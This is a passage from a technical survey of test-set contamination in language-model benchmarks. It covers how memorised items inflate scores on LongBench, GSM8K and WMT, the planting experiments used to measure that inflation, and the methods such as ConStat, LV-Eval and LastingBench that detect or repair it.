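The difference score equals reading ability only if *b* is zero, meaning that no question can be answered both from memory and from the documents. Otherwise it understates reading ability, usually by more for models that know more. GPT-3.5's *r* on HotpotQA could range from 19.9, if *b* is zero, to 51.6, if the model could also find every remembered answer in the documents. For ChatGLM2, the range is 28.1 to 45.1.

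If memory and reading are independent, *b* is the product of *m* and *r*, and *r* is the difference score divided by the share of questions that the model cannot answer from memory. This puts *r* at 29.1 for GPT-3.5 and 33.9 for ChatGLM2, so ChatGLM2 still leads, but by less. But questions that are easy to answer from memory are probably also easier to answer from the documents, which would raise *b* and could put GPT-3.5 ahead. To find out, researchers would need to count how many questions each model answered correctly in both conditions, in only one, or in neither.

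Differences in how models word their answers add to the uncertainty. In tests by An and colleagues, Claude's F1 on Natural Questions rose from 9.8 to 57.8 when the instructions included the number of words in the reference answer. If a model writes longer answers when it has no documents, its closed-book score falls and its difference score rises, even with the same memory and reading ability. Models also differ in their willingness to guess. In a sample of 200 NarrativeQA items with shortened texts, Shaham and colleagues found that GPT-4 declined to answer 30 times because the answer was missing, and Claude five times. Declining to guess without documents lowers a model's closed-book score and so raises its difference score.

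Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, use a filter instead of subtraction. They give a model each question without its documents and exclude the question if the answer scores above a threshold. For example, a model correctly answered a question about an ancient kingdom that arose after the fall of the Qin dynasty both with and without the text. The filter removes questions the model answers by a lucky guess as well as those whose answers it has memorised. If researchers apply it separately to each model, the models are tested on different sets of questions.

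They then compare a model's score on long inputs with its own score on short ones:

LongScore = (score at a given length − base score) / base score

The base score is the average at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. Without the filter, memory would distort LongScore in the opposite direction from the difference score. A model that answered 30% of the questions from memory and never read the documents would score 30 at every length. Its LongScore would be zero, which would suggest perfect resistance to long inputs. Its difference score would also be zero, but this would mean that the documents did not help. Yang, Jin and colleagues therefore need the filter, especially since they reuse HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

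### From one dataset to the overall score

Bai and colleagues average the datasets within each category and then average the six categories. HotpotQA is one of four multi-document datasets, so ten points of inflation there would have this effect:

multi-document score: 10 / 4 = 2.5 points

overall score: 2.5 / 6 ≈ 0.4 points

Adding 0.4 points to any one model's overall score would not change the ranking, because the closest two of the eight models tested are 0.7 points apart. If a model's scores on all three Wikipedia datasets were inflated by ten points each, its overall score would rise by 1.25 points, enough to change some places.

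The multi-document ranking is more sensitive to inflation. GPT-3.5 averages 36.2 and ChatGLM2-6B-32k averages 34.7. If ten points of GPT-3.5's HotpotQA score were inflation and ChatGLM2 had none, GPT-3.5's corrected average would be 33.7, below ChatGLM2's. Just over six points would be enough to reverse their order. Three lower-ranked models are within 0.3 points of each other, so little more than one point on HotpotQA could reorder them. With 200 items per dataset, though, chance alone could produce differences of that size.

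Bai and colleagues advise readers to look at the categories separately, because the synthetic tasks can dominate an overall average. GPT-3.5 scores 51.0 on those tasks, while five of the other models score below 6. The advice is sensible, but HotpotQA makes up a quarter of its category's score and only one twenty-fourth of the overall score, so any inflation in HotpotQA results counts six times as much when the categories are read separately.

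Yuan and colleagues warned in 2024 that possible leakage was biasing the scores of mainstream long-context benchmarks. LV-Eval, LastingBench and LongBench v2 rewrote or replaced old questions, but other developers kept reusing them unchanged. A full run of LongBench can take 15 to 30 hours on eight graphics cards, so Huang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MiniLongBench*, cut the benchmark to 237 items, 13 of them from HotpotQA. Across more than 60 models, the rankings estimated from the smaller set had a correlation of about 0.97 with the original rankings. But if researchers average the scores on the 13 HotpotQA items directly, one memorized answer can add 7.7 points to a model's HotpotQA score, compared with half a point in LongBench.

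## Measuring how much exposure raises a score, 2022 to 2026

Finding test items in the training data does not establish that they raised the score, because items that many websites copy may also be easier. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting randomly chosen test items in the training data. Exposed and unexposed items are then equally difficult on average, so the difference between the model's scores on them estimates *e* − *u* in the inflation formula.

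### Memorised labels that do not help

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, mixed labelled film-review sentences from SST-5, a dataset with five sentiment classes, into Wikipedia text. They trained two versions of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words, on this mixture and later fine-tuned them on SST-5's training examples. The two versions had about 110 million and 345 million parameters.

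Memorisation is how much more often the pretrained model fills in the correct label for planted test sentences than for others. Exploitation is how much more accurate the model is on the planted sentences than on others when it does the task after fine-tuning.

A model can retain test labels without scoring noticeably higher. When the smaller model was trained on 200 copies of each item among 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, its memorisation reached 60 points and its exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies among 600 million tokens, memorisation was still 15 points, but exploitation was below one point.

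Exposure in the first third of pretraining led to as much as 17 points of exploitation, while exposure in the last third led to none. One reason is that the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of text changes the model, fell steadily during training. When Magar and Schwartz held it constant, late exposure had more effect.

### Large gains in machine translation

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each trained on 325 billion tokens. They removed the roughly 10% of WMT'23 translation test items that the training data already contained, then added 1, 10 or 100 copies of remaining items to the data. They inserted the copies 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or at random points between 30% and 90%. Their main measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based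 on the short word sequences it shares with the reference.

Planted copies that included both the source sentence and its translation raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points and the smaller model's by up to about 9. Copies of only one side had small and inconsistent effects, which is consistent with the GPT-3 audit, where passages without their questions had a weak effect. Gains on WMT'23 were up to 26 points larger than on WMT'24, which had not been planted, so a general improvement in translation does not explain all of the gain.

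Early exposure raised scores the most at first, but much of the gain faded. With 100 copies, the larger model's score for German to English jumped to about 70, then fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. Late exposure left a larger final gain, and exposure spread through training left the largest. Spread-out exposure is also the most realistic case, because developers usually shuffle their training data.

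Kocyigit and colleagues cite Magar and Schwartz as evidence that contamination late in training inflates scores more, but Magar and Schwartz found that late contamination led to less exploitation. The two experiments differ in the type of model, the task and the fine-tuning stage, so neither result refutes the other.

### How exposure fades

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, planted copies of questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA, in training data and held back 10,000 other questions for comparison. They measure training length in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The table gives accuracy for models trained on one times that amount, with the copies spread at random through the data. The paper gives two different figures, 32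 and 36 copies, for the third level of repetition.

| Parameters | Held-back questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 or 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies add 6 points to the smallest model's score and almost 16 to the scores of the two largest. Bordt and colleagues infer from the 774-million-parameter model that a single copy could add as much as 3 points.

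The gains from planted questions do not carry over to other questions. In a separate check, a model that scored over 97% on planted questions got 42.2% on held-back ones, while a model trained without the planted questions got 41.9%. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates in all the benchmarks and had to filter them out before planting anything. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and ARC-Easy, share a question about waves transferring energy.

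Longer training on new text can remove the score gain from contamination. With 12 copies of each test question in the training data, the smallest model gained 18 points when trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but had no measurable gain at 15 times that amount. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies between the first and second Chinchilla amounts. After one further Chinchilla amount of clean text, every level of repetition still raised the score. After five, even 144 copies made no difference to accuracy. When they kept repeating the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, some of the gain remained.

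In another experiment, researchers added four copies of each benchmark question to the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, partway through its training. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After another 25,000 training steps, 87% of that gain had disappeared, but about two points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the planting experiment and confirmed that forgetting occurs, but still found a statistically significant effect of 144 copies after training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. The lowest level of repetition also had a significant effect, but the levels in between did not. The paper attributes this pattern to differences between the groups of questions. Those differences might also explain the effect at 144 copies.

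### Weight decay as a guide to forgetting

Weight decay, a standard part of training, shrinks all the model's parameters slightly at every step and so gradually reduces the direct contribution of earlier updates. If γ<sub>*i*</sub> is the learning rate at step *i* and λ the decay setting, the share of an update from step *s* that remains at step *t* is

(1 − γ<sub>*s*+1</sub>λ)(1 − γ<sub>*s*+2</sub>λ) … (1 − γ<sub>*t*</sub>λ)

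With λ = 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0003, for example, this product falls to 5% after about 100,000 steps. In Bordt and colleagues' smallest model, the effect of planted questions faded faster than the product, so they use it as a cautious estimate of forgetting in models too large to experiment on. By this estimate, OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

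This offers limited reassurance about Llama 3, because a test item that occurs once in shuffled data has only a one-in-ten chance of falling in the first tenth of that data. The estimate also leaves out the indirect effects of an early update on all the later ones.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Kocyigit and colleagues found that contamination produced large, lasting score gains, which were greater in the larger model, while Bordt and colleagues found that such gains can disappear. Much of this difference comes from the amount of training per parameter.

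Kocyigit and colleagues trained both of their models on 325 billion tokens. That is 325 tokens per parameter for the smaller model (16 times the Chinchilla amount) and 41 for the larger one (twice the Chinchilla amount). Bordt and colleagues' smallest model had a large gain at twice the Chinchilla amount and none at 15 times, so a gap like the one in the translation experiment can arise between models of the same size. Kocyigit and colleagues acknowledge that they probably trained the smaller model for longer than its size warrants.

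The same arithmetic explains why early exposure lasted in the larger translation model. After the 30% point, it trained on about 228 billion more tokens, or 1.4 times its Chinchilla amount, and Bordt and colleagues still found gains after one such amount. The smaller translation model trained on 11 times its Chinchilla amount after that point and should have forgotten the items, yet Kocyigit and colleagues report inflation regardless of when exposure occurred. Some of that inflation may be real improvement from good translation examples, or BLEU may be sensitive to traces of memory that multiple-choice accuracy misses.

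Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on both 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with the same planted texts, to separate the effects of model size and training length. They found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training corpus. Models could also forget texts that appeared only early in training.

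Model size still seems to matter when training data grows in proportion to it. In Bordt and colleagues' table, the gain from four copies rises with model size up to 774 million parameters and then levels off. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, also trained on 20 tokens per parameter and found that larger models benefited more, though their largest had only 344 million parameters.

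Among current models, a few copies of an item should matter least in small models trained on very many tokens for their size. The largest models may be more affected. Llama 3 405B, for example, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 37 per parameter, close to the ratio of the larger translation model.

### Exposure that returns after fine-tuning

Most of these experiments tested models straight after pretraining, but developers normally fine-tune a model before releasing it. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) added five copies of test items from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MBPP, a set of programming tasks, to the training data. After 25 billion tokens of further training, the contaminated and clean models scored almost the same. The gap between their scores returned after fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data contained no test items.

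Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, also brought the gap back. But it also raised scores on related, unplanted benchmarks, so part of that gain was real improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning raised scores only on the planted benchmarks. A clean result for a pretrained model therefore doesn't rule out inflated scores in the product that developers build from it.

Schaeffer and colleagues found a different pattern when they fine-tuned models on the training split of MATH, a set of competition problems. The models became better at predicting the test solutions if pretraining had included fewer than 10 copies of the test set, and worse if it had included more. Fine-tuning apparently made the heavily exposed models forget some of what they had memorised. The models were very small, and the finding is about how well they predicted the reference solutions, not how often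 they answered correctly.

A few copies of a benchmark in the fine-tuning data can be enough to raise a score. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six mathematics and science benchmarks. A version fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each benchmark averaged 53.3%. However, fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average more, to 61.2%.

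### New questions for models with secret training data

Outsiders cannot plant items in a commercial model's training data, but they can compare its score on a public benchmark with its score on new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 human-written problems designed to match GSM8K.

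Comparing scores on GSM8K with scores on new problems works only if the two sets are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues matched the new problems to GSM8K in number of solution steps and size of answers. People given four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 new ones. Two models whose training data was older than GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

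The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Several families, including Phi and Mistral, scored lower at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models can solve new problems even if they trained on the old ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they doubt that its developer removed test data from the training set for only that model.

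Leaked test items do not fully explain the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test set tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a second model to grade solution steps, and this process may have passed on GSM8K's reasoning indirectly. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K items in their training data but almost no drop.

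These results describe models from 2024 and earlier. Zhang and colleagues committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025, so later models may have trained on it. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, report that some models scored higher on deliberately garbled versions of 100 test questions than on faithful copies. This may be a sign of memorization, but the researchers did not know what the models had trained on.

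### How ConStat estimates inflation

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) call a model contaminated if its score on a benchmark is significantly higher, relative to other models, than its score on a similar reference benchmark would predict. This definition is closer to score inflation than to the presence of test items in the training data, and it includes inflation from other causes, such as choosing the model version that scores best on the benchmark.

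The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a reference benchmark. It can contain reworded versions of the original items, new items of the same kind, or items from another benchmark for the same task.
2. Score a set of reference models on both benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models and added a random guesser.
3. Sort the scores on each benchmark separately and pair them by rank, lowest with lowest and so on. Fit a smooth curve, *H*, through the pairs. It converts a score on the reference benchmark into the expected score on the original.
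4. Subtract the expected score from the actual one: δ = actual score − *H*(reference score).
5. Repeat the calculation many times with random resamples of the models and items. The spread of the results gives a margin of error for δ and the probability of so large a value without contamination.

In one illustration, two models both score 72.1% on the original benchmark. The first scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which the curve converts to an expected 37% on the original, so δ, the gap between the actual and expected scores, is about 35 points. The second model's δ is about 4 points, which is within the margin of error. The curve corrects for differences in difficulty, so the two benchmarks don't have to be equally hard, whereas a direct comparison like GSM1k requires them to be.

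To test ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned two small models in many ways on half of a benchmark's items, or on reworded versions of them, and used the other half to measure the true score inflation. ConStat detected 98% of the 61 contaminated models when the reference benchmark had new items, and its estimates closely followed the true values (*r*² = 0.94).

Among public models, it estimated 8.3 points of inflation for Mistral-7B on GSM8K and 6.6 for Llama 3 70B on the science benchmark ARC. It estimated 3.4 points for the Llama 2 70B chat model on HellaSwag, with a lower bound of 1.3. The Llama 2 audit's figures imply about 0.9 points for the base model.

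ConStat measures inflation only relative to the reference models, so it detects nothing if all of them are equally contaminated. Its estimates also depend on the reference benchmark. The small model Phi-2 appeared to have 36 points of inflation on GSM8K when the reference was MathQA, a multiple-choice test. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect the difference in format was responsible, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning and MathQA requires an immediate choice.

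### Items that have changed since the model saw them

A composite benchmark often rewords, reformats, lengthens or rescores its source items, so exposure to the originals may help a model less. The best evidence is on rewording. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on reworded or translated test items and then tested them on the originals. They translated HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, into C and MMLU into Chinese.

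| Model | Benchmark | Original model | Trained on reworded items | Trained on translated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 45.3 | 82.0 | 74.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 |
| CodeLlama 7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 67.7 | 45.7 |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 14.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | – |

These gains are far larger than accidental exposure is likely to cause. The models were trained on the MMLU items 16 times, then tested with no other training in between. They also weren't compared with models fine-tuned on different problems of the same type, so some of the gain may come from training on that type of problem rather than from exposure to the test items.

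Schaeffer and colleagues got the opposite result when they planted original MATH problems in pretraining and tested on altered ones. With about 100 copies, scores on the original problems rose to near their maximum, but the models solved almost no problems in which only the wording or only the numbers had changed. The models could not solve MATH problems without exposure either, so they may have been too weak to recognise a restated problem. In the larger *Hubble* models, Wei, Godbole and colleagues likewise found no gain on MMLU from planting paraphrased questions in pretraining.

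ConStat's test models fall between these extremes. For those fine-tuned on GSM8K's original items, the estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as large when measured against new questions as when measured against reworded ones. Rewording therefore removed roughly 44% of the gain (1/2.28), and the other 56% carried over to the reworded questions. That average covers only models whose scores dropped detectably when the wording changed. The gain from exposure thus carries over to reworded items after concentrated fine-tuning of a capable model, but these experiments show no sign of this after pretraining.

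Kocyigit and colleagues tested the effect of format by planting translation examples in training data, either as complete pairs or as separate source sentences and translations. The separate texts raised scores less than the pairs did, but more than the translations alone, so a model can gain from an item even when it saw the parts separately. Complete pairs still raised scores throughout when they replaced BLEU with MetricX, a neural network that grades translations.

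None of these experiments lengthens its planted items the way LongBench lengthens HotpotQA's, so they don't show how well a model recalls an answer when thousands of words of unfamiliar text come before the question. Researchers could plant a random half of HotpotQA's validation items in training data in their original form, then test the model on both halves with short and long contexts. The difference in score between the halves at each length would measure how much of the inflation remains when the context is longer.

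Answer length probably matters too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that models recalled longer memorised solutions less reliably, especially when they chose words with some randomness. A few copies may therefore be enough for a two-word HotpotQA answer, while a GovReport summary of several hundred words would need many more.

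## Rewriting old questions or replacing them, 2024 to 2026

A developer who suspects that models have memorised a source dataset can either replace its questions or alter them so that the memorised answers are no longer correct. Altering questions takes less work, but it may also make them harder, so a lower score does not prove that memorisation had inflated the original score.

### Replacing names and phrases in LV-Eval

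LV-Eval consists of eleven question-answering datasets in English and Chinese, nine of which reuse questions from earlier public datasets. Two of the nine come from MultiFieldQA, a part of LongBench, which is itself a composite benchmark. Each question has five contexts, ranging from about 16,000 to 256,000 words.

Yuan and colleagues replaced words in six of the datasets so that models could not answer from memory. For each item, an annotator picked keywords or phrases in the question and answer and wrote a substitute for each. The annotators made the same substitutions throughout the context and revised them until it contained no contradictions. They avoided synonyms and changed as many words as possible. The new statements could be false in the real world, as long as the context still supported the answer. The 1,924 substitutions took about 19 person-days.

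For the Malfunkshun question, an annotator might rename the singer, the album and both bands. "Malfunkshun" would then be a wrong answer, and the question would no longer contain the names that point to it.

The table shows the effect on 124 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. The scores are a variant of F1 that gives zero when the output has too few of the answer's keywords.

| Model | No context, original | No context, replaced | 16,000 words, original | 16,000 words, replaced |
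|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 3.52 | 2.43 | 6.48 | 4.10 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-32k | 12.24 | 4.96 | 28.48 | 21.32 |
| Yi-6B-200k | 16.11 | 6.06 | 30.71 | 23.84 |

After replacement, Yi-6B-200k and ChatGLM3-6B-32k lost about 60% of their scores when tested without context. Replacement therefore removes most of what these models could answer from memory. The drop does not show whether they had learned the answers from Wikipedia or memorised HotpotQA, because a question about an invented band is equally hard in either case.

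The scores with context are harder to interpret. If replacement only removed remembered answers, a model's score should fall less with the context than without it, because the model would keep any answers it could also find in the text. Yi's score did fall less (6.9 points with context, 10.1 without). ChatGLM3's fell by about seven points in both conditions, which would mean it could find almost none of its remembered answers in the text. Part of its drop may have another cause, though with 124 questions a difference of a few points could be chance.

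Replacement also lowered some scores on newly written questions. On the English questions from MultiFieldQA, which LongBench's developers wrote in 2023, it lowered ChatGLM3's score from 41.5 to 33.5, but the model's score on the Chinese questions did not change. Yuan and colleagues also wrote an English question and inserted the fact needed to answer it at 200 different positions in long texts. Replacing the keywords lowered LongChat-7B's score from 65.5 to 42.3 and Vicuna-7B's from 24.7 to 0.7, while Yi's rose from 36.9 to 41.8. No model could have memorised this question before its publication, so replacement can change scores considerably even when no test item has leaked.

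Yuan and colleagues mention one possible reason, which is that a model may detect that the altered text is factually wrong and give the true answer instead. They count this as a failure to follow instructions, because the model was prompted to rely only on the context. This scoring is defensible, but the resulting drop does not measure how much memory had inflated the original score.

### How LastingBench rewrites an item

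LastingBench automates the repair and applies it to four of LongBench's datasets. Fang and colleagues first look for signs of memorisation. They flag an item if any of these things happens:

1. The model answers correctly without the documents.
2. The model has the documents but gives a wrong answer when the question is reworded without changing its meaning.
3. The model has the documents and still gives the original answer when the question is changed to contradict the original.

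GPT-4o wrote the altered questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, took the tests that determined which items to rewrite.

Next, to find the evidence, a strong reasoning model answers the reworded question and quotes the sentences it used at each step. A search program then retrieves the passages from the context that are most similar to the question, answer and reasoning combined. If the model cannot answer from those passages alone, the search starts again.

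The third step is counterfactual rewriting, which changes the facts in an item's source text so that a remembered answer becomes wrong. A language model generates a plausible but false answer and edits the text to support it, leaving unrelated details alone. In the Malfunkshun item, the edited passage might name an invented band, Silver Harbour, as Andrew Wood's earlier group. The question stays the same, but the correct answer is now "Silver Harbour".

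The program produces several rewrites and chooses between them by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens, where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the model gives to token *i* after the preceding ones,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)

If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Fang and colleagues choose the rewrite with the highest value of

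perplexity of the question alone − perplexity of the question after the rewritten evidence

They interpret a high value as a strong contradiction of the model's knowledge. But the formula, as written, favors rewrites that make the question's wording easier to predict. Its first term is the same for every rewrite, so the choice depends only on the second term. If the question has a perplexity of 12 after one rewrite and 8 after another, the program picks the one that gives 8. A rewrite could lower the perplexity by repeating words from the question, whether or not it contradicts anything the model has learned.

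The procedure edits only the retrieved evidence and, unlike LV-Eval, does not check the rest of the context afterward. If another passage still names Malfunkshun as Wood's band, a model could read the text carefully, give that answer and be marked wrong.

### What the three tests detect

In the first test, nine models had exact-match scores from 0.26 to 0.41 on HotpotQA and from 0.07 to 0.27 on MuSiQue, with GPT-4o highest on both. Knowledge of Wikipedia could also explain these scores, as it could in LongBench's own closed-book test.

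The share of flagged items was 81% for 2WikiMultihopQA, 77% for MultiFieldQA's English questions, 71% for HotpotQA and 61% for MuSiQue. The MultiFieldQA questions are the newest of the four sets. They may have leaked after 2023, but if exposure over time were the main cause, their rate should have been lower than HotpotQA's, which had been public for five years longer.

The second test probably explains much of this result. It flags an item whenever the model gets the reworded question wrong, even if the model has simply misread a document. Eleven models had exact-match scores between 0.27 and 0.49 on MultiFieldQA with the original questions and documents. If the test required an exact match, and DeepSeek-R1 scored no higher than this on the reworded questions, the test would flag more than half the items even if the model had memorised nothing.

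Rewording can also raise scores. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Phi-4 improved from 0.63 to 0.80 and Claude 3 Haiku from 0.60 to 0.70, while Qwen3-8B fell from 0.83 to 0.50. Losing access to memorized answers cannot explain an improvement, so the wording itself must affect scores. Qwen3-8B's fall is more suggestive of contamination, but at 0.33 it is larger than the model's closed-book score of 0.27, so the answers it could recall without the documents cannot explain all of it. Either the documents helped the model recall more answers, or it had become used to the original phrasing. 2WikiMultihopQA's questions come from templates, so training on other questions from the same templates could have made that phrasing familiar.

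The third test has a different weakness. The original answer is still in the documents, so a model that overlooks a change in the question can copy that answer without remembering anything. On HotpotQA, Claude 3 Haiku gave the original answer to 40% of the contradictory questions, GPT-4o to 18% and DeepSeek-V3 to 13%. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had the two highest closed-book scores. If both tests mainly measured memorisation, the models should rank more similarly on them.

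### Scores after rewriting

The table gives exact-match scores on HotpotQA. For the random version, Fang and colleagues had a model invent a random alternative answer and rewrite the evidence to fit. They kept the other steps unchanged.

| Model | Without documents | Original | Random rewrite | Counterfactual rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
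| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Every model scored lower after counterfactual rewriting. But for eight of the ten, the random version alone produced more than 60% of the drop. Fang and colleagues conclude from the remaining difference that the counterfactual version resists cheating better. This does not follow, because the remembered answer is wrong in both versions. The further drop more likely means that the counterfactual text is harder to use, perhaps because it conflicts more with what the model has learned.

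The size of the drop also suggests that lost recall is not the only cause. If rewriting removes a model's remembered answers and leaves its reading ability unchanged, then Qwen3-32B could answer 26% of the questions from memory, 41% by reading, and 64% in at least one of these ways. Only 3% could be answered both ways (26 + 41 − 64). Chance alone would give about 11%, and the true overlap is probably higher because the same questions tend to be easy both ways. The calculation gives less overlap than chance for seven of the eight models with a closed-book score. It could mislead if the documents help a model recall answers that it cannot produce without them.

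The effect varied on other datasets. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.83 to 0.53 on 2WikiMultihopQA. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.51 to 0.39, but five of the eleven models scored higher after rewriting, including Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from 0.23 to 0.33. The new evidence may have stated the answer more plainly than the original.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured how unfamiliar facts affect models' performance on questions that no model had seen. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, wrote 12 new questions for each, and created ten fictitious versions in which invented names, dates and numbers replaced the real ones. Rules kept each version coherent, for example by making subtotals add up and keeping events in the same order. An AI agent drafted the material and 15 people checked it, which took about 200 hours. The checkers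 corrected almost half of the question-answer pairs, so a fully automatic procedure like LastingBench's may well introduce errors.

All nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions in the fictitious versions. The largest drop for any question type was 15.7 points. Yet the models' wrong answers were rarely the real-world ones, which they would have given if they had been reciting from memory.

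Some of the questions had the same correct answer in both versions, so a remembered answer would still have been right. Even on these, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 6.0 points on reasoning questions and GPT-OSS-20B lost 3.3. Familiar names and facts evidently make a text easier to reason about. Developers who rewrite a benchmark remove both this help and any memorised answers, and the total score doesn't separate the two effects.

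### Two criteria for a repair

None of these comparisons includes a version of the same model that is known to be uncontaminated. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* that without one, nobody can tell how far a score should fall. GPT-4o's drop from 0.69 to 0.45 on HotpotQA could be too small, too large or about right.

The researchers contaminated models on purpose. They started with 14 models and kept the ten that passed three contamination tests, although passing does not prove that a model is clean. They then fine-tuned each model on each of five benchmarks. In the mild condition, they mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 other training examples. In the intensive condition, they trained the model on the benchmark alone, three times. Intensive contamination raised scores by 4 to 19 points on MMLU and by 13 to 54 points on TruthfulQA,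 a test of common misconceptions.

A good repair, by their account, has to meet two criteria. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the repair. Resistance is the share of repaired questions on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result. In symbols, if *H* is the proportion of questions on which two sets of results differ,

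fidelity = 1 − *H*(clean model on original, clean model on repaired)

resistance = 1 − *H*(clean model on repaired, contaminated model on repaired)

Comparing results question by question reveals errors that don't show up in the average. Suppose a clean model answers questions 1 to 6 of a ten-question test correctly before a repair, and questions 3 to 8 correctly after it. Its score is 60% both times, but four results have changed, so fidelity is only 0.6.

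Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, make the same point about repairs that leave the benchmark unchanged but alter how a contaminated model generates its answers. If such a repair makes half the questions too hard and the other half too easy by the same amount, the average score is correct even though the score for every question is wrong. Because repeated runs of the same model can disagree, they also object to marking each question right or wrong from a single sample, and instead estimate the probability of a correct answer from many samples.

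Sun and colleagues tested 20 repairs. Sixteen preserve a question's meaning, for example by replacing words with synonyms, translating the text or shuffling the answer choices. MPA combines six such changes. The other four repairs build a new question from an old one, as in "analysis extension", which asks about relationships between the concepts in the old question. The table shows selected results after mild contamination. RepliQA is a set of questions about invented people, places and events.

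| Repair | MMLU, fidelity | MMLU, resistance | RepliQA, fidelity | RepliQA, resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 1.000 | 0.709 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.773 |
| Translation to Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.995 | 0.710 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.962 | 0.966 |
| MPA | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.957 | 0.871 |
| Analysis extension | 0.666 | 0.970 | – | – |

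Sun and colleagues found that small edits kept fidelity high but hardly improved resistance to contamination, while larger edits improved resistance but lowered fidelity. No meaning-preserving repair was significantly more resistant than the unchanged version on all five benchmarks. The four repairs that generate new questions were significantly more resistant on both benchmarks where they were tested, but their fidelity was only 0.66 to 0.77.

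Low fidelity sometimes meant that rewriting had damaged the question. MPA changed TruthfulQA's "At what age can you vote?" to specify the United States, which made the original answer wrong. Analysis extension turned a question about the products of a simple chemical reaction into one comparing several kinds of neutralisation. For another generated question, the language model supplied a wrong reference answer.

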